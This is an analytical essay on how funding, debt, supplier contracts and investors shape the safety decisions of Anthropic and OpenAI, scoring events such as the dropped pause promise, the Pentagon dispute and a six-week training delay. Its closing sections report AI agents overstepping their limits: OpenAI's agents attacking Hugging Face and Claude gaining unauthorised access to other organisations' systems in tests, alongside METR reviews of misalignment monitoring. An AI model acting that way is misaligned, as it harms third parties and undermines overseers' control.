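Departures are hard to interpret because many people leave any company once they can sell their shares. A researcher who retires at 35 with $20 million may have no complaint about the company. An observer should compare departures among safety researchers with those among other employees who had similar holdings, and look at where the researchers who leave go and what they say.

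Pay is easier to check, because listed American companies must publish details of their top executives' pay. A bonus that depended on launching a model by June would be strong evidence of commercial pressure, even if nobody admitted it had affected a decision. As a controlled company, Anthropic does not need an independent pay committee, so its shareholders should look closely at who approves such terms. OpenAI will have to publish comparable information when it makes its registration statement public.

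## What a shortage of funds does to a mission

Anthropic can absorb a fall in its share price partly because it has just raised so much money. AI companies order computing capacity long before they know how much customers will spend. If revenue or investors' interest then falls, a company without such reserves must cut its plans or raise money on the funder's terms. Twice since 2023, OpenAI's dependence on outside money has helped its investors get much of what they wanted.

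### Fixed bills and uncertain revenue

Anthropic typically secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Its customers commit to much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

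This mismatch magnifies the effect of a fall in sales. Suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion a year, owes $50 billion for computing and spends $5 billion on everything else. If its revenue falls by a quarter, a $5 billion surplus becomes a $10 billion shortfall, because the computing bill stays the same.

The company could live on its cash reserves for a while. It could cancel some contracts for computing capacity, but rivals might take that capacity, and replacing it could take more than a year. It could also cut research that won't earn money soon, including some safety research. If the directors reject all of these options, they have to raise money from people who know how badly the company needs it.

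If a lab short of money scaled back its plans, the public might benefit, because the lab would build powerful models more slowly. But Anthropic's founders think their influence depends on staying at the frontier, so they would see a deep cut as damage to the mission as well as the business. That could make them more willing to accept a funder's terms.

Dario Amodei has acknowledged that too little computing capacity would send Anthropic's customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

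### Four days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day. The directors had the legal power to do this, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

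Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, much of it as computing on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service where OpenAI trained and ran its models. Forbes reported that some investors hoped Microsoft would withhold that computing to force Altman's return. No public evidence shows that Microsoft threatened to, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the partnership would continue. But late on Sunday he announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people.

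On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That position was defensible in principle, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity, not the company, but the directors could hardly have pursued the mission without staff.

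The pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to sign. Its valuation was about three times what investors had paid that spring, so shares worth $1 million then would have sold for about $3 million.

Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to his return. Three of the four who had dismissed him left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The share sale went ahead in early 2024.

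Employees also had reasons other than money to revolt. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors had given them little explanation for dismissing him. The dispute may not have been about safety. OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. However, Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

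Employees might be more divided over a dangerous model than they were over Altman's candour, so the crisis is weak evidence of how a pure safety dispute would end. It is much stronger evidence that voting control has limits, because the directors had every vote they needed but relied on people who opposed them for staff, computing and the next buyers of shares.

### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI's investors could use funding terms, rather than another revolt, to get a new corporate structure. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. News reports said the money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. The investors also wanted it to remove the cap on their returns.

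That December, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. It said that investors providing so much capital needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares in a company with a less unusual structure.

SoftBank set a tighter deadline in March 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. OpenAI would receive $10 billion first and the remaining $30 billion around the end of the year. If the company had not restructured by December 31, the total could fall to $20 billion. A director who opposed the restructuring therefore had to consider that OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion.

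Regulators limited what this pressure could achieve. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank still went ahead with the investment. The restructuring closed on October 28, 64 days before the deadline, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

| Party | What it gained | What it gave up or did not get |
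|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and other investors | Ordinary shares with no cap on returns, in a company that can list | The right to elect directors |
| Microsoft | About 27% of the company, a $250 billion cloud order and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 | The first right to supply OpenAI's computing |
| The nonprofit | A 26% stake and the power to appoint directors | All profits above the old cap |

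OpenAI also gave up a power that mattered to its mission when it renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. Previously, its board could decide that the company had reached AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel has to verify that decision, and Microsoft's rights cover models developed after AGI.

The investors' terms may have changed the timing more than the outcome, since OpenAI's management also wanted a simpler structure. But the episode shows that funders can put a mission's legal protections up for renegotiation even if they hold no votes. It also shows why an outside enforcer matters. If a funder asked Anthropic to weaken the Trust, no attorney general would have the same power over the deal, because Anthropic has never been a charity.

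### Why OpenAI's listing moved to 2027

OpenAI's leaders have explained the timing of its listing in several ways. The table shows how the explanations and the search for money overlapped.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| By June | Finance chief Sarah Friar tells staff that OpenAI will list in 2027 or sooner |
| June 8 | OpenAI announces its confidential filing but sets no date |
| June 26 | Bloomberg reports that OpenAI may wait until 2027; other reports have Altman holding out for a $1 trillion valuation |
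| September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion |
| September 11 | Altman rules out a 2026 listing and cites safety |
| Late October | OpenAI lowers its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion |
| December 1 | OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, with the funding round still open |

*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) describes what a delay costs existing investors. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the news. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its own shareholders had bet on an early listing.

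Altman gave the safety explanation about 11 weeks later. He told Fortune that "everything happening with safety" made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that, days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI.

OpenAI was already considering delaying its listing in June for other reasons, so safety cannot be the original reason for the delay. Stan (2026) makes this point in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* but adds that the changing explanations do not make the latest one untrue. By September, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had given Altman new reasons to wait.

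Still, postponing a listing does not make any model safer. OpenAI did not name a safety target it had to meet before going public. On September 10, the day before the interview, it unveiled a version of ChatGPT for financial firms that used its new GPT-6 Astra model. Altman could reasonably answer that a private company has more freedom to be careful with its next model, since it has no public share price to protect. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had delayed a profitable release at the same time.

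Valuation explains the June reports well, but not everything that happened afterwards. By September, OpenAI was seeking a private valuation well above the $1 trillion that Altman had reportedly wanted, and it still did not list. It might have feared that public investors would pay less. Readiness is harder to test as an explanation, because almost any company can say it needs more time. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether executives find the distant future easier to discuss than present problems.

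Price and readiness are therefore the most likely original reasons for the delay, and safety may have reinforced the decision later. The difficult funding round does not prove that OpenAI was hiding a shortage in September, since some of the round's trouble came later. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), from HedgeCo.Net, reports that some investors reduced their commitments as an end-of-October deadline arrived. AI shares fell sharply the same day. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and planned to approach wealthy families and individuals for more.

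By December, investor interest had fallen short of expectations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Sources in Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) had described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. Selling $20 billion of shares at the lower valuation would dilute existing owners by only 1.6%, and no public report suggests that the new investors asked for changes to the Foundation's powers. They would have more leverage if OpenAI returned a year later with less cash and stagnant revenue.

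### Suppliers who are also owners and lenders

Anthropic's commitments have grown since October, when Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. Its filing, as amended on November 10, lists $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total in an earlier amendment excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

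Anthropic may not have to pay the full total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of it is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. For example, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will supply capacity that could cost $3.1 billion a month, but from early 2027 either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have much firmer contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up the minimum payments Anthropic owes them even if it doesn't use the cloud capacity. All three also own shares in Anthropic, as does the chip company Broadcom.

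| Supplier | What Anthropic owes | What the supplier provides besides computing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | A 13.4% shareholder; up to $10 billion of further financing |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | A 14.6% shareholder; up to $15 billion of further financing |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | A shareholder that bought more shares in November |
| Broadcom | Rent under a chip lease | About $1 billion of share purchases; up to $42 billion of loans for the rent |

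Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end the three cloud agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover undelivered capacity. Pausing training for safety reasons would not release Anthropic from the minimum payments.

KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story, reports that the loans could finance about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It warned investors that some defaults could make a large part of the rent due immediately and limit its ability to use the loans to pay.

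The loans would also be expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can use them only for rent and never receives cash. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% for loans issued while Anthropic is in breach. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. A $10 billion loan left unpaid for five years would grow to about $15.6 billion at 9% and $19.0 billion at 13%.

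Other lenders depend on Broadcom as well. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value, up to the amount of the most senior debt. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that such promises make borrowing cheaper because suppliers with long track records agree to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying.

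The suppliers therefore have power over Anthropic, but they also have a lot to lose. If Broadcom forced Anthropic into default, it would damage one of its biggest customers and might have to cover other lenders' losses. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic would lose value. Zinner points out that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, all the suppliers earn more when Anthropic uses more computing, so they have little reason to welcome a long pause in training.

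### How long Anthropic's money would last

A simple calculation shows how far Anthropic is from needing a rescue. It rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts January 2027 with $248 billion, about what it had after its listing.
- It pays its $70.7 billion of commitments for the year to September 2027 in equal monthly instalments, and then spreads the rest of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 evenly.
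- All other costs stay at $2 billion a month, roughly what its recent margins imply.
- It receives no new financing, makes no new commitments and cancels nothing, except where the table says otherwise.

From October 2027, the commitments would cost:

**($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ 39 months = $9.8 billion a month**

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. In the cases below, monthly revenue changes in January 2027 and then stays constant.

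| Case | Monthly cash flow to September 2027 | Monthly cash flow from October 2027 | When cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles | +$3.4 billion | −$0.5 billion | Not before 2031 |
| Revenue stays flat | −$2.2 billion | −$6.1 billion | November 2030 |
| Revenue halves | −$5.1 billion | −$8.9 billion | August 2029 |
| Revenue halves, and Anthropic buys another $50 billion of computing a year | −$9.2 billion | −$13.1 billion | October 2028 |

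Anthropic is in a strong position by this measure. Flat revenue is already a pessimistic assumption for a company growing so quickly, and it would still leave nearly four years of cash. If revenue halved, the money from the listing would make its cash last about 13 months longer.

The last two rows show the choice between cutting plans and finding new money. If Anthropic lost half its revenue but tried to keep up with rivals, it might need outside funds ten months earlier than if it froze its plans. It could instead cancel the SpaceXAI contracts. At full capacity, that would save $3.1 billion a month until they would have expired, about a third of the gap from October 2027 if revenue halves.

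The pressure would begin well before the money ran out. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a company expecting to run out of cash in August 2029 would have to decide between February and August 2028 whether it could afford more. It would still have over $100 billion then, but its directors might already start making concessions.

OpenAI's leaked finances allow only a cruder estimate. At this year's rate of use, its $130 billion would last until about October 2029. If it also lost half of its roughly $50 billion of annualised revenue without cutting costs, the money would run out a year earlier, in October 2028. A completed $20 billion funding round would then add three to four months. OpenAI's computing bills will probably rise as new capacity arrives, which would bring both dates closer.

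### Terms that leave the charter alone

A funder can influence a lab's safety decisions without amending its charter. Contracts can penalize the lab financially for being cautious, even while the Trust or the Foundation keeps all its formal powers.

| Term | Example | How it could discourage caution |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue target | Google's financing for Anthropic | A delayed model can cost the company financing as well as sales |
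| Capacity milestone | Amazon's financing, in steps of $5 billion | The company gets money for expanding |
| Minimum payment | Anthropic's cloud contracts | The company pays for idle computers during a pause |
| Restructuring deadline | SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI | Directors must settle governance questions before a date that the funder chose |
| Key-person clause | Invented for Anthropic | Dismissing the chief executive lets the lender demand repayment |
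| Board-change clause | SandRidge Energy's debt | Replacing most of the directors lets lenders demand repayment |

For example, Anthropic can draw the money from Google only if it meets conditions that include a target for revenue over the previous 12 months. It has exceeded its targets so far. Suppose the target is $60 billion and Anthropic is on course for $62 billion, but it delays a model and loses $3 billion in sales. Google could then defer the remaining $10 billion of financing, which would leave Anthropic $13 billion short rather than $3 billion.

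Such terms put a company's financing at risk when it most needs the money, because that is when it is most likely to miss a revenue target. Anthropic's filing shows that the target exists, but Rijo notes that the company blacked out the figures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long a safety delay could last before it put the financing at risk.

A key-person clause would be more direct. Lenders sometimes insist on one when they think a company's value depends on its leader. If Anthropic's debts fell due when Dario Amodei left, the charter would be unchanged and the Trust's directors could still vote to dismiss him, but they would first have to find the money to repay the lenders.

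SandRidge, an oil and gas company, had promised its lenders that it would offer to buy back $4.3 billion of debt if shareholders replaced most of its directors without the existing board's approval. In 2013 a Delaware judge ruled that the directors could not withhold approval simply to keep their seats. To withhold it, they needed evidence that the rival candidates would seriously harm the company or its lenders. A similar clause at Anthropic could discourage the Trust from using its power to replace most of the board, though the ruling would help the Trust resist that pressure.

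No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has accepted either clause. Anthropic filed its credit agreement with its registration statement, so anyone can check it for these clauses unless the company has redacted the relevant passage. OpenAI's loan terms may become public when it publishes its own filing.

### The Gulf memo

Investors can also gain influence that no written term gives them, as Amodei warned in a memo that Wired published in July 2025. He told staff that Anthropic planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although doing so would probably enrich dictators. He called this a real downside and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

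He argued that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wanted purely financial investments and still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, because they could give authoritarian governments control over powerful technology. He also expected critics to accuse the company of hypocrisy.

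Amodei recognised that refusing formal concessions might not be enough. An investor that may contribute to the next round has what he called "soft power", since the company has a reason not to upset it. For example, Anthropic's executives could soften their position on a policy that a sovereign wealth fund's government dislikes before asking the fund for another $5 billion, even if the fund never mentions the policy.

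The memo is unusually informative because Amodei wrote it for employees, not investors or journalists. It shows that he knew the investment conflicted with Anthropic's principles and chose to accept it anyway. Whether Anthropic put money ahead of its mission depends on how much the mission requires it to stay at the frontier. If staying there is necessary, Anthropic sacrificed one part of its mission for another; otherwise, it relaxed a principle to grow faster. The need to stay at the frontier could justify taking money from almost any source, so the argument would be more convincing if Anthropic also named investments it would refuse.

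Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. Anthropic names MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm, among the significant investors in a 2026 round. There is no public evidence that either has influenced a decision about a model, and Anthropic needs their money less now that it has listed its shares.

OpenAI has gone further in its dealings with the Gulf. Emirati investors and the investment firm Coatue are leading its funding round, which has not yet closed. In 2025, OpenAI also announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi, the kind of arrangement that Amodei wanted to avoid.

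## The record so far, scored

In his Gulf memo, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would relax a principle to get funding. In his public essays, he dwells on choices that went the other way. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

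A chief executive's list of sacrifices will tend to leave out the times the company chose revenue over its mission. A fairer record includes decisions that embarrass each company as well as those it advertises. The questions for each decision are what it cost investors, which powerful people or groups opposed it, whether a body responsible for the mission acted, whether ordinary motives explain it equally well, and whether outsiders can verify the account.

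### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place first. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that commitment. Time reported that the company would still consider a delay if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust.

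Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while its competitors continued. Anthropic replaced its old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have outsiders review some of them. Kaplan's argument is worth taking seriously, because a pause by one careful company could leave careless ones to develop the most advanced models.

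The rival explanation is that keeping the promise was about to become expensive. Anthropic had announced $30 billion of new investment twelve days earlier, and its models were improving quickly. No investor has publicly said they asked for the change, but it removed a rule that could have cost all of them money.

Directors chosen by the Trust sat on the board at the time, and no trustee or director publicly objected. Suppose a company with a binding mission would drop such a promise half the time, for Kaplan's reason, and a company without one would do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, which would lower a 50% estimate that the mission binds to 38%. This is mild evidence against Anthropic, but dropping the promise also affects how to judge later events, because any pause after February 2026 would be management's choice.

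The policy has continued to change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company governs and reviews the reports. Some revision is inevitable as researchers learn more, but outsiders now have to track the thresholds as well as the models.

### The Pentagon's terms

Three days after publishing the weaker policy, Anthropic took its most expensive stand so far. The US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it let the Pentagon's February 27 deadline pass. Amodei said the company could not in good conscience agree.

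President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for businesses tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon blocked the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case continued.

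The contract was small for Anthropic, but the designation threatened sales to every company that works for the military. Finance chief Krishna Rao told the court that it could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters reported in early March that some investors were pressing for a way to calm the dispute. Anthropic kept talking to the Pentagon but did not give up the two exclusions.

Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude went to the top of Apple's US app chart the day after the deadline, and giving way might have driven researchers out. Anthropic's revenue then grew quickly for the rest of the year, so the cost may have been far below what Rao feared. But Amodei could not have counted on any of this when he refused, and a company interested only in revenue had an easier option.

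This is the best evidence of sincerity in either company's record. If sincere leaders would refuse in half of such disputes and purely commercial ones in a tenth, the likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise a 20% estimate of sincerity to 56%. The case is also some evidence of protection, because investors who disliked the policy could not easily replace the person responsible for it, though none of them is known to have tried. It provides almost no evidence about enforcement, because no public account shows the Trust forcing the decision on a reluctant chief executive.

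OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day and said its contract ruled out the same two uses. On paper, OpenAI's Foundation has more power over its company than Anthropic's Trust does, so the companies' different responses probably reflect their leaders' judgement of what they could safely sign, not the strength of their legal structures.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

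The clearest sign of the Trust at work came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and several security companies, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

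According to press reports, trustees encouraged the restriction. If so, this is the only known case that year of the Trust influencing a decision about a model. But encouragement is much weaker than a veto, and executives seem to have wanted the restriction too, so the trustees did not have to overrule anyone. No investor publicly complained.

Anthropic later told buyers of its shares that this had cost it substantial revenue, but gave no figure that would let outsiders weigh the lost sales against its other motives.

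Those motives were strong. The model was expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity. If criminals had used it to shut down a hospital, the company would have faced lawsuits and perhaps government restrictions. Announcing a model too dangerous to sell was also excellent publicity, and many of the organisations that received it were large customers. This resembles the earlier hypothetical delay with a partly commercial reason, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A trustee's email that had changed an executive's mind would be much stronger evidence.

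### The six-week delay in training

Anthropic's first big safety decision as a listed company came on November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

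Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, harder to steal. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A rough ceiling on the cost comes from Anthropic's recent growth of about $5.2 billion a quarter. If all of that growth depended on new models and slipped by six weeks, the loss would be:

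**$5.2 billion × 6 ÷ 13 = $2.4 billion of revenue a quarter**

That loss would last until the company caught up. The real figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models.

The delay does little to slow AI itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about ten hours per week of delay, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic has continued its other research and can use what it learns in the meantime.

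The estimate shows that Anthropic gave up less of its lead than "six weeks" suggests. But it doesn't measure the whole benefit, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous models arrive on almost the same date.

Lifland expects more from another promise in the essay, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. If the company did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the forecasting model predicts a median delay of about two weeks in fully automating that research and about four weeks in automating nearly all white-collar work. For now, Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

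Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also described a pause in launches. A company loses sales immediately when it holds back a finished model, but only months later when it delays training a new one. If the pause lasts, it could therefore be better evidence of mission governance than the training delay.

Some readers suspected that the training delay was no real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) on LessWrong, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both points are reasonable, and settling the question would require seeing Anthropic's internal schedule.

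The company also had reasons to want good publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to improve security, which would protect its most valuable asset as well as the public. But a convenient gap in the training schedule does not explain why, according to Amodei, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

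Investors gave no sign of opposing the delay to Anthropic's next model, though the rise in its share price that day had several other possible causes. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) points to bargain-hunting after the shares had fallen below their offer price, and to a wider rally in which Alphabet gained 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so investors may have bought shares because of what its models could do rather than because of the delay.

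No public account credits the Trust with the decision. Under the old scaling policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it missed the required standard. In November, management raised the standard, judged that the company had not met it, and kept the right to decide in January whether the company had met it. This is modest evidence that management was sincere, but it is almost no evidence of enforcement.

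### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested some of Anthropic's safety claims. Its reviews show how much an outsider can learn when a company cooperates.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

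METR was similarly critical in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

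Anthropic showed the reviewers its internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Without those examples, a careful member of the public would have come away too confident. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its new policy of publishing reports for outsiders to criticise has therefore produced real criticism, which counts in favour of the February revision.

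METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from October six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic can still remove confidential evidence, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

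METR could still publish its main conclusions, including some that were awkward for Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

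Outsiders can therefore check some of what Anthropic says about its models, with help from an evaluator that has seen more than it can publish. METR's reviews cover models and safeguards, and do not establish how much a delay cost investors or whether a trustee asked for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove.

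### OpenAI releases models it rates "Critical"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It rated both models "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity risk. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, OpenAI said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It must therefore have either specified such safeguards since then or changed the rule.

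In that version, a model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. The rating is based on the model's abilities, regardless of what its safeguards let customers do.

OpenAI's case for release depends on its safeguards working. A less flattering explanation for the release is that the company needed a strong product while it was trying to raise as much as $30 billion and its revenue was falling behind expectations. Both explanations can be true, since a company can believe its safeguards work and also have a financial motive to believe it.

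The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had the power to stop both launches. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in May about two earlier delays, but the committee's part in the Astra decisions is not public. It may have examined the safeguards and approved them, demanded changes, or let management decide.

Releasing the models was the profitable choice, so the releases don't show that the mission prevailed over profit. They don't show that it failed either, because a conscientious committee would also approve a release it thought safe. Because the committee has been silent, the releases are slight evidence against its power. Even a short public explanation of why it let a "Critical" model go ahead would give outsiders some reasoning to judge.

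The decisions on Astra and Claude Mythos Preview were several months apart, which gave software companies time to repair flaws and both labs time to improve their safeguards. Comparing the decisions without accounting for that gap would unfairly make OpenAI look reckless. Cotra also notes that both labs reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after a series of incidents.

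### OpenAI's reports of its own failures

OpenAI has disclosed bad news about its agents while preparing to sell shares. In July 2026, the month after it announced its confidential filing, it revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company says it has since published detailed reports on the attack.

Such reports could frighten investors and help people who sue the company, but concealment could hurt it more. A company that leaves known risks out of its listing documents invites lawsuits, and California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January. The Hugging Face attack would probably have come out anyway, because it affected another company.

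OpenAI's openness is also in dispute. In a November lawsuit, California accuses the company of withholding details of incidents from the state's investigators, although OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents remain unpublished.

Anthropic has made similar disclosures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had announced three of them in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some relevant transcripts, which contained the fourth case. Staff found them in August while preparing material for an outside check by METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

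There is no public sign that the Foundation or the Trust ordered any of these disclosures, or that investors tried to prevent them. The disclosures are evidence of candour, with clear limits, but little can be inferred from them about who controls either company.

### What an ordinary company might have done

Anthropic's policy revision, the Astra releases, and OpenAI's incident reports and listing delay would look much the same at a conventional technology company, though the comparison is rough. Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Companies without a mission body also release profitable products they consider safe enough, report security failures when the law or an injured party leaves them little choice, and postpone listings when they dislike the price.

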